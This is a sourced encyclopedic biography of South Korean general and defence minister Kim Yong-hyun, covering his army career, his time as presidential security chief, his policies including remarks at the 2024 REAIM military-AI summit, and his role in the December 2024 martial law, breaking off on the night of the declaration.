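# Kim Yong-hyun: army general, presidential security chief and South Korean defence minister

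## Who is Kim Yong-hyun, and how did he rise from army officer to presidential security chief?

Kim Yong-hyun (born 25 June 1959) is a retired South Korean army lieutenant general who served as defence minister from 6 September to 5 December 2024. South Koreans know him chiefly for his part in the martial law that President Yoon Suk Yeol declared on the night of 3 December 2024. Martial law is emergency rule in which the military takes over civil powers, and South Korea had not seen it for 45 years. The National Assembly voted it down within hours. Yoon accepted Kim's resignation on 5 December, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Yoon accepts Defense Minister Kim Yong-hyun's resignation, names successor* (2024). Kim later testified at Yoon's impeachment trial that he had recommended martial law, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-defense minister claims responsibility for martial law, shields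 embattled president* (2025). Courts have since convicted him in four criminal cases. Before becoming minister, he spent 35 years in the army, organised the presidential office's move across Seoul and ran the agency that guards the president.

### School, academy and commands

Kim comes from Masan, a south-coast port that is now part of Changwon, but he finished school in Seoul. He graduated from Chungam High School in 1978, one year ahead of Yoon, according to KoreaWho's *Kim Yong-hyun* (2024), an online profile. Several Chungam graduates later held security posts under Yoon, and critics called them the Chungam faction. Kim and Yoon had only a slight connection in the 1970s. Kim headed the student defence corps, a military-style body that the government had substituted for student councils, and by his own account he asked to meet Yoon after hearing about a younger pupil who was good at his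 studies. They lost touch when Kim joined the army.

Kim entered the Korea Military Academy, the four-year college that trains career officers for the South Korean army, in the year he left school. He belonged to its 38th class and took his commission in 1982. Academy classmates come up for promotion at about the same time and compete for fewer posts at each higher rank, so they are both an officer's network and his rivals. Kim did well in that competition for a long time, becoming a colonel in 2003, a brigadier general in 2007, a major general in 2010 and a lieutenant general in 2013.

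Kim alternated between command and operations staff posts. Geum's *Kim Yong-hyun Appointed Head of Security Office* lists a staff job at army headquarters, then operations officer of the 1st Corps, then command of the 17th Infantry Division. He led the division, which covers Incheon and the coast west of Seoul, from 2010 to 2012. After his first operations posting at the Joint Chiefs of Staff (JCS), he took over the Capital Defense Command.

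That command defends Seoul. One of its units, the 1st Security Group, guards the city centre and the hills behind the Blue House, the compound where South Korea's presidents lived and worked until 2022. Its commander therefore prepares to hold the capital against a North Korean attack and, in peacetime, supplies soldiers for the outer protection of the president, two jobs that most countries would give to different people. Yoon's aides later cited the second job to explain why a retired general should run the president's bodyguard.

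From 2015 to 2017, by NK News's dates, Kim was chief of operations at the JCS, which directs the operations of South Korea's army, navy and air force. The three services recruit, train and promote their own people, but operational orders go from the defence minister to the JCS chairman and then to the field commands. The operations chief draws up those orders and sees that they are carried out. Kim had wider responsibility in this post than in any other of his military career, and he learned from the inside how the chain of command worked.

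### Why he retired with three stars

Kim was at one point a strong candidate for JCS chairman, the country's highest uniformed post, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Kim Yong-hyun, Nominee for Minister of National Defense*. He was not appointed and never received a fourth star.

Kim's first setback came in September 2016 under the conservative president Park Geun-hye, when her defence minister, Han Min-goo, chose Kim's academy classmate Leem Ho-young as deputy commander of the Combined Forces Command. This joint headquarters would lead American and South Korean troops in a war, and its deputy commander is always a South Korean four-star general. The news agency Newspim reported the selection in a one-line news flash by 송, *해군참모총장에 엄현성 합참 차장, 임호영 연합사 부사령관 내정(속보)*. Leem held the post until 11 August 2017, when he handed it over to Kim Byeong-joo at a ceremony that Fichtl (2017) described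 in *Combined Forces Command's new No. 2 knows missile defense, Brooks says*.

By then the liberal president Moon Jae-in was replacing the whole top command. Jun (2017) reported in *Air Force chief to lead Joint Chiefs of Staff* that Moon promoted six lieutenant generals to four stars that week. One was an air force officer. The other five became army chief of staff, deputy commander of the Combined Forces Command and commanders of the three field armies. The new army chief, Kim Yong-woo, had run strategy and planning at the JCS while Kim Yong-hyun ran operations. The chairmanship went to an air force general for the first time in 23 years. No four-star post was left for an army officer whom Moon had not picked, and Kim Yong-hyun retired that November.

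He left the army as a lieutenant general, a three-star rank in South Korea. Some English profiles give his rank as "major general", which is a translation error. Geum's profile contains this error but also uses the words "three-star general".

As far as the record shows, two governments with opposite politics each had the chance to promote Kim and chose someone else. Almost a year before Moon's promotions, under a president from the other political camp, another member of Kim's 38th class had become a four-star general. KoreaWho reports one explanation for why Kim's promotions stopped, which is that Moon's government preferred generals who had not graduated from the Korea Military Academy. This view has some support. Officials told Jun that Moon wanted a better balance between the services in armed forces that the army dominated, and he had already made a retired admiral his defence minister.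 But three of the five army officers Moon promoted were academy graduates from classes below Kim's, so an academy background did not rule out promotion.

The reports of resentment are weaker evidence. In December 2024, after Kim's arrest, Korean journalists reported that he had hated Han for choosing Leem. He may have, but these accounts of his feelings were published some eight years after the event, when South Koreans were looking for the causes of martial law. They don't establish, as some retellings claim, that a missed promotion explains everything he did afterwards.

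Little is publicly known about Kim's years after he left the army, and most of it comes from an opponent, Boo Seung-chan, a lawmaker of the liberal Democratic Party and former defence ministry spokesperson. Boo examined Kim's finances before his 2024 confirmation hearing as minister. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Candidate Kim Yong-hyun's Confirmation Hearing*, Boo said that a Seoul court had fined Kim 1 million won (about $750) for failing to report a job at the law firm Daeryuk Aju, and that his declared assets had grown from 640 million won in early 2018 to 1.44 billion won in August 2022. Boo called the increase suspicious. Kim's team said the money came from legitimate savings and consulting fees from private companies, and that he had bought his apartment to live in.

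### Yoon's adviser

Kim returned to public life through Yoon. Accounts differ on how long they had been friends. Korea Pro's *South Korea's next defense minister faces balancing loyalty and responsibility* (2024) correctly says Kim had known Yoon since high school, but KoreaWho dates their close friendship to the years after Kim's retirement, when Yoon was prosecutor general and people described Kim as his drinking companion. The later date fits better with what else is known. Yoon fell out with Moon's government, which suspended him in 2020, and Korea Pro credits Kim with introducing Yoon to influential people during that period. Both men had a grievance against the government, which had passed over Kim and was trying to push Yoon out, although nobody has shown that this drew them together.

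In August 2021 Kim joined Yoon's campaign for the conservative nomination as an adviser on foreign and security policy. Korea Pro calls him the first member of the team. After Yoon won the nomination, Kim chaired the defence policy subcommittee of the party's election committee.

South Korea's conscript army is shrinking because the country's birth rate has been falling for decades. During the campaign, Kim argued for using artificial intelligence and other advanced technology in military systems, relying less on numbers of soldiers, and combining conscripts with volunteers. Conscripts would receive 2 million won a month (about $1,470), recognition of their service as work experience, and extra points when they applied for public housing. On the alliance with the United States, he held familiar conservative positions. He supported more batteries of THAAD, an American missile-defence system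 that China objects to having in South Korea, and warned against hurrying the transfer of wartime command over South Korean troops from the United States to Seoul. The Stimson Center, an American think tank, describes him as having pushed for policies to improve conscripts' welfare throughout his career.

### The move to Yongsan

After Yoon won the election in March 2022, the first big task he gave Kim was to help move the presidential office out of the Blue House, as Yoon had promised. Kim became deputy head of the transition team's task force on the move. Profiles by Geum and The Asia Business Daily credit him with leading the decision to choose the Defence Ministry compound in Yongsan, a district in central Seoul. On 20 March, the day Yoon announced the choice, Kim took reporters' questions about it in the transition team's press room.

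Kim gave his fullest defence of the project at his confirmation hearing two and a half years later. He said the Blue House stood for authoritarian power and that the president had kept a promise by leaving it and giving it back to the public. He told lawmakers he did not think this was something to criticise, according to The Korea Times (2024). The Stimson Center gives greater security as a second reason for the move.

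Many critics doubted that a president needed to leave a site that had housed the country's leaders for over seventy years, which is a matter of taste as much as of policy. The more serious complaints were about speed and money. Yoon put the bill at 49.6 billion won, around $40 million, when he announced the move, but the Democratic Party expected the true cost to be many times higher because the ministry's own offices now had to move too. Boo, who had worked in that ministry, told the hearing that the transition team had acted in haste and had broken the relevant laws when it allocated extra budget to the project. Kim's reply, as The Korea Times reported it, addressed the purpose of the move but not the charge about the budget.

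Korea Pro notes that critics also said the move to Yongsan created unnecessary security risks, and it lists two lapses from Kim's time as security chief. In December 2022 a North Korean drone entered the no-fly zone around the Yongsan office, and in 2023 reports emerged that the United States had bugged the building. Neither incident proves that the Blue House would have been safer, since drones can fly there too and an ally able to listen in on one office can probably listen in on another. The drone incursion was also at least as much a failure of military air defence as of the president's bodyguard. Still, both incidents made it harder to argue that the move had improved security.

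### Head of the Presidential Security Service

On 1 May 2022, Yoon's chief of staff, Jang Je-won, named Kim as the new government's first head of the Presidential Security Service (PSS). The PSS protects South Korea's president, the president's family, office and residence, and visiting foreign heads of state. It answers directly to the president, and its budget and staff numbers are secret. According to Geum's report, Jang's reasons were that Kim had commanded the capital's defences and knew how to secure a fixed zone, and that the president was about to move into a new one.

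Kim's appointment returned the post of security chief to the military, where many earlier chiefs had come from. His predecessor, Yoo Yeon-sang, had joined the service through open recruitment in 1992 and worked his way up, and was the first chief in 32 years to come from that route, according to Son's *Presidential Security Service Produces First 'Public Recruitment' Chief*. Kim's successor in 2024 was a former police officer, a background the presidential office had looked for this time, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Top Graduate of Police Academy*.

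South Koreans have reason to care who holds this job, because under the military-backed governments of the 1960s to 1980s some security chiefs became among the most powerful men in the country by controlling access to the president. In *역대 대통령경호실장 유형분석*, 조 (2012) asked veterans of the service to classify fourteen past chiefs by whether they wielded political power and whether they had professional expertise in protection. Four had both. Four had power without the expertise, among them Cha Ji-chul, whose hold over access to President Park Chung-hee in the 1970s is still the standard warning. Three had expertise without power, and three had neither. The study predates Kim by a decade, but by its criteria he clearly had power, since he was one of the president's closest aides and the press repeatedly named him as a candidate to run the National Intelligence Service. His expertise is harder to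 judge, because he had never worked in the PSS but had gained some of the relevant experience at the Capital Defense Command.

Cha's name came up within months. In November 2022 the PSS published a draft decree that would have let its chief command and supervise the police officers and soldiers who work alongside its agents in presidential security zones. Opposition politicians saw it as a return to the 1970s. The service replied that its chief already directed these people and that the draft only formalised the practice. Protecting a president does require one person to be in charge on the spot, but the critics worried about giving a standing legal power over troops and police to an official whom parliament does not confirm and who answers only to the president.

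The public came to know Kim's PSS for removing protesters from Yoon's events. On 18 January 2024 Yoon attended a ceremony in the south-western province of North Jeolla, where Kang Sung-hee, a lawmaker from the small left-wing Progressive Party, urged him to change the way he governed. Agents lifted Kang up and carried him out of the hall. The presidential office said that Kang had pulled on Yoon's hand during a handshake and refused to let go, and that the agents had treated this as a threat to the president's safety. The following month agents removed a graduating student who had shouted a protest at Yoon during a degree ceremony. The office again cited security rules and the need to keep order.

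Opposition parties called the removals a violation of constitutional freedoms, and some of their lawmakers demanded Kim's dismissal, Korea Pro reported. The justification is stronger in Kang's case than in the student's, because the student had only raised his voice. Refusing to let go of the president's hand is at least physical, and bodyguards have to decide in seconds, but that does not explain why they had to carry Kang out of the room once the two men were apart. In both incidents, agents held a hand over the protester's mouth, and a Korean phrase for mouth-gagging became shorthand for Kim's time in charge. KoreaWho's profile of him uses a version of the phrase, "Mouth Shut", in its headline.

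Two other disputes from these years concern influence outside the service. The first began when a young Marine drowned in July 2023 while searching for flood victims. Marine investigators passed their findings to the police, and the opposition accused the presidential office and the Defence Ministry of interfering to protect senior officers. Call records later showed that Kim had spoken several times with the defence minister, Lee Jong-sup, shortly after the investigators handed over the file. The Democratic Party argued that Kim had used the calls to exert influence, which he denied. The timing of the calls is a fair reason to ask questions, but the records don't show what the two men said.

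The second dispute was about his old classmates. Asia Economy's *Nominees for Defense Minister Kim Yong-hyun's Contemporaries Occupying Key Positions* counted seven members of the academy's 38th class who had obtained public or military-related posts while Kim ran the PSS, based on data that two ministries had given to the Democratic lawmaker Choo Mi-ae. One became ambassador to Timor-Leste and another consul general in Yokohama. Jung Jae-gwan, who had served with Kim on the relocation task force, became the first retired brigadier general to chair the Military Mutual Aid Association, a post that had usually gone to officers one or two ranks higher. An adviser to the head of the intelligence service had a conviction for ordering illegal surveillance of politicians. Choo said the class had enjoyed a heyday under Kim. His side replied that the appointments had gone through normal procedures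 and that he had no way to take part in them. The list does not show that Kim made any of the appointments, and Yoon's government tended to give such jobs to retired officers.

Kim kept the president's confidence despite all this. On 12 August 2024 Yoon nominated him as defence minister. The presidential chief of staff, Chung Jin-suk, recommended him to the press as a man who "understands the intentions of the commander-in-chief better than anyone else", according to Daum News' *Yoon names new national security adviser, defense minister in surprise reshuffle*.

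## What did he do and say as defence minister?

Yoon nominated Kim as defence minister on 12 August 2024, in a reshuffle that few people expected. Yoon made the sitting minister, Shin Won-sik, national security adviser and gave the previous adviser, Chang Ho-jin, a newly created job as special adviser on foreign affairs and security. Many commentators attributed the changes to worries about the region's security, according to the Stimson Center. The Democratic Party, which held a majority in the National Assembly, suspected a different motive, and its lawmakers asked Kim about it at his confirmation hearing on 2 September.

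### The Chungam charge and Kim's answers

Park Sun-won, a Democratic lawmaker, told the hearing that several key military posts had gone to Chungam High School graduates with personal ties to Yoon, and that they could play a critical role in imposing martial law. One was Yeo In-hyung, who led the Defense Counterintelligence Command, the military agency for counter-espionage and internal security. The Korea Times (2024) reported that some of Park's colleagues suggested the government might use martial law to suppress protests as Yoon's political troubles grew.

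The theory rested as much on the posts these men held as on the school they had attended. Under the Martial Law Act, the president declares martial law, and either the defence minister or the interior minister can recommend it. The interior minister, Lee Sang-min, was also a Chungam graduate. In 1979, under martial law, General Chun Doo-hwan used his command of the counterintelligence agency's predecessor to take control of the army, and then of the country.

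Kim disagreed, and pointed out that earlier defence ministers had also shared a high school with the counterintelligence commander of the day. He told lawmakers that martial law did not fit the times, asked which citizens would accept it in today's South Korea, and doubted that the army would go along with it. But he later testified that he had recommended the declaration of martial law, which the Assembly voted down within hours.

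Choo Mi-ae, another Democratic lawmaker, speculated that Kim would put loyalists in important jobs when the armed forces reshuffled their senior commanders in October, a month after he was due to take over. As the attacks went on, Kim replied that a confirmation hearing was no place for "false propaganda based on misinformation". Yoon's People Power Party also rejected the martial law theory.

The lawmakers had little evidence against Kim on the day of the hearing. In the exchanges that The Korea Times reported, they relied on school ties and appointments, which ordinary favouritism could explain just as well. Their warning about martial law and Kim's part in it proved correct three months later, but that does not by itself show that Yoon had picked him for that purpose in August.

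### Taking office without the Assembly's approval

Yoon appointed Kim on 6 September, four days after the hearing and, as NK News noted, without parliamentary approval. South Korea's constitution requires the Assembly's consent for a prime minister but not for other ministers. For them, the Assembly holds a hearing, and the committee in charge can adopt a report with its opinion of the nominee. If no report arrives by the legal deadline, the president can ask for one again, wait a few more days and then appoint the nominee anyway. An opposition majority can therefore use the hearing to embarrass the president, but it cannot stop the appointment. After the appointment, the Assembly can impeach the minister by majority vote.

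Article 87 of the constitution bars the president from appointing anyone on active military service to the State Council, South Korea's cabinet. The rule protects civilian control of the armed forces, because a serving general who became defence minister would belong to the organisation he was supposed to supervise. South Koreans had reason to want this safeguard after the army officers' coup of 1961 and the decades of military-backed rule that followed.

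The requirement that the defence minister be a civilian is a weak safeguard, since the law sets no waiting period between leaving the forces and becoming minister. Most defence ministers have been recently retired officers. Kim had been out of uniform for almost seven years, so he met the requirement easily, but he had spent his whole earlier career in the army. In July 2025, Ahn Gyu-back became the first defence minister from a civilian background since 1961.

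### North Korea and the American alliance

In his inaugural speech, Kim promised an "immediate, strong, and decisive response" to any North Korean provocation and said that such provocations would "mark the regime's end", according to South Korea's Ministry of National Defense's *Any provocation from North Korea will result in severe consequences* (2024). He called his approach "peace through strength" and said it required soldiers with more fighting spirit, realistic training and bigger exercises with the United States. The Stimson Center saw this as a continuation of Shin's approach.

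The idea behind such a threat is that leaders who fear for their own survival will not provoke the South. This is harder to apply to small incidents, such as the balloons full of rubbish that North Korea was sending across the border in 2024, because no South Korean government would destroy the regime over them. A minister who promises overwhelming punishment for any provocation must either leave some provocations unanswered or risk a much larger fight. In October that year, North Korea accused the South of flying drones over Pyongyang, and the flights later became the subject of a criminal case against Kim.

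Kim also devoted a good part of his inaugural speech to soldiers' living conditions. He called morale the cornerstone of any military and promised better pay, food, clothing and housing. He told reporters the same day that the ministry was considering raising junior officers' pay at twice the rate for government employees. The plan, which still needed the budget authorities' agreement, was to raise pay by 6 per cent for lieutenants and the lower grades of career sergeant, and by 5 per cent for captains and master sergeants.

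Kim's statements on nuclear weapons drew more attention abroad. South Korea has no nuclear weapons and relies on extended deterrence, the American promise to defend it with every kind of force, including nuclear weapons. At the hearing Kim said a South Korean bomb "could be one of the options". He had already said that all options were open if the American promise alone could not deter the North. In earlier years he had judged that North Korea was unlikely ever to disarm completely, and argued that the South should consider either developing its own nuclear weapons or asking the United States to bring back the tactical ones it once kept there.

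Shin had taken a different view. According to The Korea Times, he had recently told a foreign interviewer that nuclear armament might "rupture" the alliance and shock financial markets. Cho Kuk, who led the third-largest party, said that Kim's openness to the option would make north-east Asia less stable. To acquire nuclear weapons, South Korea would also have to leave or break the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it has signed.

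Kim did not propose doing either. He always described the alliance and extended deterrence as the normal basis of policy, and in his inaugural speech he promised to develop them further, calling the alliance "nuclear-based". At the hearing he kept a possibility open, perhaps to put pressure on Pyongyang or to get firmer guarantees from Washington. His remarks were still awkward for the government, whose official policy was to rely on American weapons to deter the North.

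Kim argued that South Korea needed several layers of missile interceptors because the North's arsenal was growing. He wanted more of THAAD, an American system that hits missiles at high altitude in the last part of their flight. Systems such as Patriot can intercept missiles that THAAD misses, at lower altitude. China had punished South Korean businesses after Seoul agreed to host the first THAAD battery, and Kim said that any further retaliation would be "a clear infringement of sovereignty". He had once voiced concern that Japan might seek nuclear arms, but the Stimson Center expected him to continue Yoon's policy of working with both Japan and the United States against the North.

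North Korea's dealings with Russia became more pressing during Kim's term. The two countries had signed a partnership treaty with a mutual defence clause in June 2024, and Ukrainian officials were finding fragments of Russian-fired shells and missiles with Korean markings. On 10 September Kim hosted defence ministers and officials from United Nations Command countries. The American-led command defended the South in the Korean War and still oversees the armistice. They demanded an end to the military cooperation, according to Daum's *South Korea, UNC member states demand end to North-Russia military cooperation*.

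The next day Kim went further at his ministry's annual security conference. He said the fundamental solution to the North's missiles, nuclear weapons and human rights abuses was a "free and unified Korean Peninsula". According to The Asia Business Daily's *Fundamental Resolution of North Korea's Nuclear, Missile, and Human Rights Issues*, he wanted to spread the value of freedom to North Koreans so that they themselves would want to unite with the South. Yoon had set out the same idea in a speech on 15 August. Unification on those terms would end Kim Jong Un's state, so the North had little reason to see it as an offer.

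Kim met Lloyd Austin, the US defence secretary, at the Pentagon on 30 October. By then North Korea was sending soldiers to Russia as well as shells. The United States estimated that about 10,000 soldiers were there and that some were moving towards the front. Kim and Austin jointly condemned the deployment, and Austin called on the North to withdraw the troops. Kim said that Pyongyang was very likely to ask Moscow for technology in return, including help with tactical nuclear weapons, long-range missiles, reconnaissance satellites and submarines.

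### What he said about military AI

Kim had argued since Yoon's election campaign that technology could make up for a shrinking supply of conscripts. In his inaugural speech he promised to move towards unmanned combat systems, so that the forces could fight better with fewer people and at lower cost, and to build up an arms industry that would help the wider economy. Three days later he addressed an international audience on the subject.

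On 9 and 10 September the defence and foreign ministries held the second summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) at a Seoul hotel. Singapore, Kenya, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands, which had hosted the first summit in The Hague in 2023, co-hosted the event. The foreign ministry counted 1,952 participants from 96 countries, including 38 officials of ministerial rank, according to Daum's *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024). The organisers did not invite Russia.

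In his welcoming speech on 9 September, Kim said that AI was dramatically improving what armed forces could do, but that it was like a "double-edged sword" because misuse could cause harm. As an example of the benefits, he said that a drone equipped with AI had "functioned as David's slingshot" in Ukraine's war against Russia. According to *South Korea summit to target 'blueprint' for using AI in the military* (Lee, 2024), Ukraine hoped that AI would help its drones overcome signal jamming and work in larger groups. Jamming can make an ordinary drone useless by cutting its radio link to the pilot, but a drone with onboard software that recognises the target can finish the flight without the pilot.

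The comparison suited Kim's plans, since he wanted roughly the same for South Korea, a smaller force with cheap, smart weapons. He used the drone only to illustrate the gains, but it also raises the hardest question in the field, which is whether a person still controls the weapon. If jamming cuts the pilot's link and the drone flies on, a person may have chosen the target earlier but can no longer call off the attack.

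Accounts of the dangers of military AI he named differ slightly. The Korea Times' *Global summit in Seoul calls for guardrails for military use of AI* (2024) quoted him on harm from misuse, while the summary in South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024 Opening Session* (2024) also mentions "unintended consequences". The difference matters because governments can try to prevent misuse by controlling who gets the technology, but they need testing and well-trained operators to prevent accidents.

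The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI* (2024) gives a fuller list. It follows Kim's phrase about the sword with three gains: stronger unmanned combat, more accurate targeting and faster operations. The main danger it lists is a malfunction that sets off an unintended conflict, possibly with mass casualties from weapons of mass destruction. The article attributes the sword phrase to Kim but doesn't make clear whether he also gave the examples, or in which speech.

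Kim asked other governments for "thorough standards and norms" on military AI. He said his ministry would keep working with them to ensure that armed forces strictly followed ethical standards. He also called for "a balanced approach" and global cooperation, according to the South Korean Ministry of National Defense's *The military application of AI is a double-edged sword* (2024). He does not propose a ban on a particular weapon or a specific limit on what a machine may decide in any of these accounts. Between sessions, he watched a demonstration of autonomous exploration robots from the state's weapons research agency and discussed defence cooperation with the Dutch and Singaporean ministers.

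Kim spoke again on 10 September, when he gave the keynote at a roundtable of ministers and other government representatives. They compared national approaches to military AI, their concerns about it and the prospects for cooperation. *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024), published by South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, records the keynote but doesn't quote it, so his welcoming speech is better evidence of what he thought.

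Foreign Minister Cho Tae-yul, who opened the summit and chaired the roundtable, was more specific than Kim. In *Opening Remarks by H.E. Cho Tae-yul* (2024), he described AI as "our strategist, field commander, and soldiers". He wanted legal reviews of new systems, and proper human supervision wherever an autonomous weapon might otherwise decide who lives or dies. He also said AI must not contribute to the spread of weapons of mass destruction. The next day, in *Closing Remarks by H.E. Cho Tae-yul* (2024), he warned of "potentially devastating misalignment with human intent", meaning systems that pursue something other than what people wanted.

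### The Blueprint for Action

Governments endorsed the summit's Blueprint for Action at the closing session on 10 September. The text, REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain* (2024), has 20 points on AI's effects on peace and security, its responsible use and its future governance. It contains a call for standards and norms similar to Kim's, but it expresses the position of many governments. According to Lee's *South Korea summit announces 'blueprint' for using AI in the military*, South Korean officials acknowledged that the document overlapped heavily with earlier principles, including a 2023 American declaration.

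The endorsing states expect AI to help commanders understand the battlefield and to make weapons more precise, which could help protect civilians. They also see uses in peacekeeping and in checking compliance with arms control agreements. But they warn of the risks of an arms race, miscalculation, escalation and a lower threshold for conflict. They trace these risks to design flaws, biased data and deliberate misuse, among other causes.

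The states used their firmest wording on nuclear weapons, agreeing that it is "especially crucial" to keep human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision to use them. The word "informing" extends the principle beyond the launch order to the warnings and analysis a leader would rely on. The states also stressed the need to stop AI from helping governments or terrorist groups obtain weapons of mass destruction.

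The Blueprint is less strict about other weapons. Humans remain responsible and accountable for what AI systems do and can never transfer that responsibility to machines. Military personnel should be able to understand, explain and trace a system's outputs, and states should develop rigorous testing and legal reviews. But the standard for the use of force is "appropriate" human involvement, which the text doesn't define, so countries could disagree about whether a drone that completes its attack after losing contact with its pilot meets the standard. The states also agreed that work on responsible use should not hamper research and development.

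Sixty-one countries endorsed the Blueprint, including South Korea, the United States, Japan, the United Kingdom, France, Pakistan and Ukraine. China, India and Israel did not. China had endorsed the shorter statement from The Hague, and its delegation took part in the roundtable in Seoul. According to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada, some observers suspected that Beijing did not want to limit itself in a military competition with the United States. The foundation also noted that China prefers rules made through the United Nations.

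The Blueprint is not legally binding and contains no inspections, penalties or deadlines. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, told Lee that it was still a step from shared understanding "towards action". *The REAIM "Blueprint for Action" Needs Skin in the Game*, published in January 2025 by RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies, argued that it would achieve little unless countries committed resources to carrying it out. By then South Korea and the Netherlands had taken the subject to the United Nations, where the General Assembly adopted a resolution on military AI in December 2024, after Kim had left office. The next REAIM summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, produced a document called Pathways to Action. Neither the United States nor China endorsed it, according to RSIS (2026), but the Spanish foreign ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists 45 other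 countries, including South Korea.

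## What part did he play in martial law, and how did he leave office?

South Korea's constitution lets the president declare martial law in wartime or a comparable emergency, to meet a military threat or restore public order. The Constitutional Court has held that a declaration requires an actual crisis that the police cannot handle alone, as Hong explains in *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading*. The president must lift martial law if a majority of the National Assembly's 300 members demand it.

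Yoon's opponents held well over half of the Assembly's seats in December 2024. At a parliamentary audit that October, Kim had said that declaring martial law would bring no practical benefit while the opposition dominated the Assembly, according to Yang's *The Fourth Defense Minister Under the Current Administration*. Martial law could last only if the Assembly failed to vote to lift it, and the main dispute about Kim's conduct is whether he tried to stop that vote.

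### The talks before December

Yang reports that Kim called three generals to meetings at his official residence while he still ran the PSS. They were Yeo In-hyung of the Defense Counterintelligence Command, Lee Jin-woo of the Capital Defense Command and Kwak Jong-keun of the Army Special Warfare Command. All three sent out troops or arrest teams on 3 December.

Prosecutors charged Kim on 27 December 2024. They alleged that Yoon had discussed martial law with him several times since at least March that year, and that practical preparations began in November, according to the Asia Business Daily's *Prosecutors Arrest and Indict Kim Yong-hyun for Leading Rebellion*. Cho Eun-suk, a special counsel (an independent prosecutor working under a special law), later took over the martial law cases. In December 2025, his team concluded that Yoon had begun preparing by October 2023. It also concluded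 that the presidential office's move to Yongsan, which Kim had organised, helped the two men conspire with generals, according to Yoon Min-sik's *South Korean ex-president Yoon Suk Yeol began preparations for martial law* (2025).

Judges have disagreed about when Yoon began planning martial law. The Seoul court that tried Yoon and Kim for insurrection found in February 2026 that Yoon decided on 1 December, two days before the declaration, and left the detailed planning to Kim. The judges thought that Yoon's earlier remarks to Kim over meals could have been mere complaints, and that the measures were too crude to have been planned for long. The Asia Business Daily's *"Seizing Parliament Is Equivalent to Treason" Yoon Suk Yeol Sentenced to Life* gives the court's summary. In June 2026 other judges, ruling on drone flights over Pyongyang, found that Yoon had been trying to create the conditions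 for martial law since September 2024, according to Financial News' *Yoon Sentenced to 30 Years in First Trial Over 'Pyongyang Drone' Allegations* (2026).

These dates do not necessarily conflict, since two men can discuss a step in March, prepare for it in the autumn and decide on it in December. But they make a large difference to Kim's role. He turned Yoon's decision into orders within about three days if the February judges are right, but had been working towards martial law since the month he became minister if the June judges are. In appealing against the February judgment, the special counsel also argues that Yoon, Kim, Kwak and Yeo settled how to carry out martial law on 9 November, according to Financial News' *Special Prosecutor on Insurrection* (2026).

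The February judges also found that Kim had not told the commanders everything. He worried about secrecy and resistance, so he hinted at their missions and left them to work out the rest. The judges thought this helped to explain why the officers' testimony later differed. But the judges who convicted Yeo in September 2026 ruled that he knew from his meetings with Yoon and Kim that the purpose was illegal, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles* (2026).

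### Noh Sang-won and the election commission

Kim collaborated with Noh Sang-won, a retired general who held no public office but had once led the Defense Intelligence Command, the military agency that runs secret agents. The February judges found that the two men had discussed martial law in considerable detail, and that Kim had made his own preparations to investigate what he called a fraudulent election.

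The Democratic Party had won the parliamentary election of April 2024 by a wide margin, and right-wing commentators claimed fraud. The Constitutional Court later gave the claim little credit, noting that the National Election Commission had fixed most of its known security weaknesses before the vote and added a manual check to the count, according to Korea Pro's *Full text* (2025), a translation of the court's ruling on Yoon's impeachment.

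Prosecutors say the plan to seize the commission took shape in November. Moon Sang-ho, who then led the Defense Intelligence Command, picked about 30 of his agents, and Noh assigned them to detain election officials once Yoon declared martial law. On 1 December the two men told a pair of colonels to go to the commission's server room after the declaration, and said the orders came from Yoon and Kim. South Koreans call this the "hamburger meeting" because it took place at a fast-food restaurant. The agents were to tie the officials up, cover their faces and take them to a Capital Defense Command bunker, according to the Asia Business Daily's *"Arrest Them All"... The Tense 'Night of Martial Law' Reconstructed*.

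The colonels heard of Kim's order only second-hand, and the prosecutors' account does not make clear whether he knew about the ropes and masks. But the prosecutors also say he directly ordered Yeo, Moon and Noh to take the commission and secure its electronic data. The February judges found that Kim and Noh had devised the detailed plan together, according to Financial News' *Kim Yong-hyun, Noh Sang-won and Others Sentenced to Prison* (2026). The two men's work on the election is also hard to reconcile with a decision taken only on 1 December, but the judges explained this by finding that Kim had prepared that part separately.

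### The recommendation and the decree

On the evening of 3 December Yoon called ministers to his office, and Kim recommended martial law. The Constitutional Court found that Yoon had briefly explained his purpose to the prime minister and nine other cabinet members but had given them no chance to express opinions. It concluded that they had not deliberated as the law requires. Kim later testified that at least one minister had spoken in favour, but did not name anyone.

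Kim defended martial law as a response to the opposition's use of its majority in the National Assembly. He said in court that Yoon was troubled by a party that ignored people's livelihoods, protected its own members and kept pushing for impeachments and special investigations. The Constitutional Court accepted that the Assembly had introduced 22 impeachment motions since Yoon took office. But only two impeachment cases were under way on the night of the declaration, and the budget cuts Yoon complained of had not passed a final vote. The court held that Yoon had ordinary remedies for all of this and did not need the army.

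Kim and Yoon both said that Kim wrote the martial law decree. It banned the activities of the Assembly, local councils and political parties, as well as strikes and rallies that incited unrest, and it ordered junior doctors who had walked out to return to work within 48 hours. Yoon removed a curfew, which Kim testified that Yoon thought outdated and inconvenient for the public. Kim also testified that Yoon, normally a careful reader, had skimmed the rest.

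Kim also typed a note telling the finance minister, Choi Sang-mok, to find reserve funds, cut off subsidies and salaries connected with the Assembly, and budget for an "emergency legislative body". Prosecutors saw this as a plan to replace parliament, and said that Yoon had handed the note over. Kim said that he had passed it on through an official because Choi arrived late. According to the Asia Business Daily's *First Witness in Impeachment Trial Kim Yong-hyun*, he described it as an idea for using the president's emergency financial powers to get past an Assembly that had blocked about a hundred government bills. He denied that the body resembled the council that had replaced the legislature under Chun Doo-hwan in 1980. His explanation is hard to reconcile with the decree he had also written, which shut the existing legislature.

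### The night of 3 December

Yoon declared martial law on television at about 22:27. Witnesses testified that Kim told Yeo a minute later to go ahead with the arrests. At about 22:30 Kim addressed senior commanders by video conference and warned that he would punish anyone who disobeyed.

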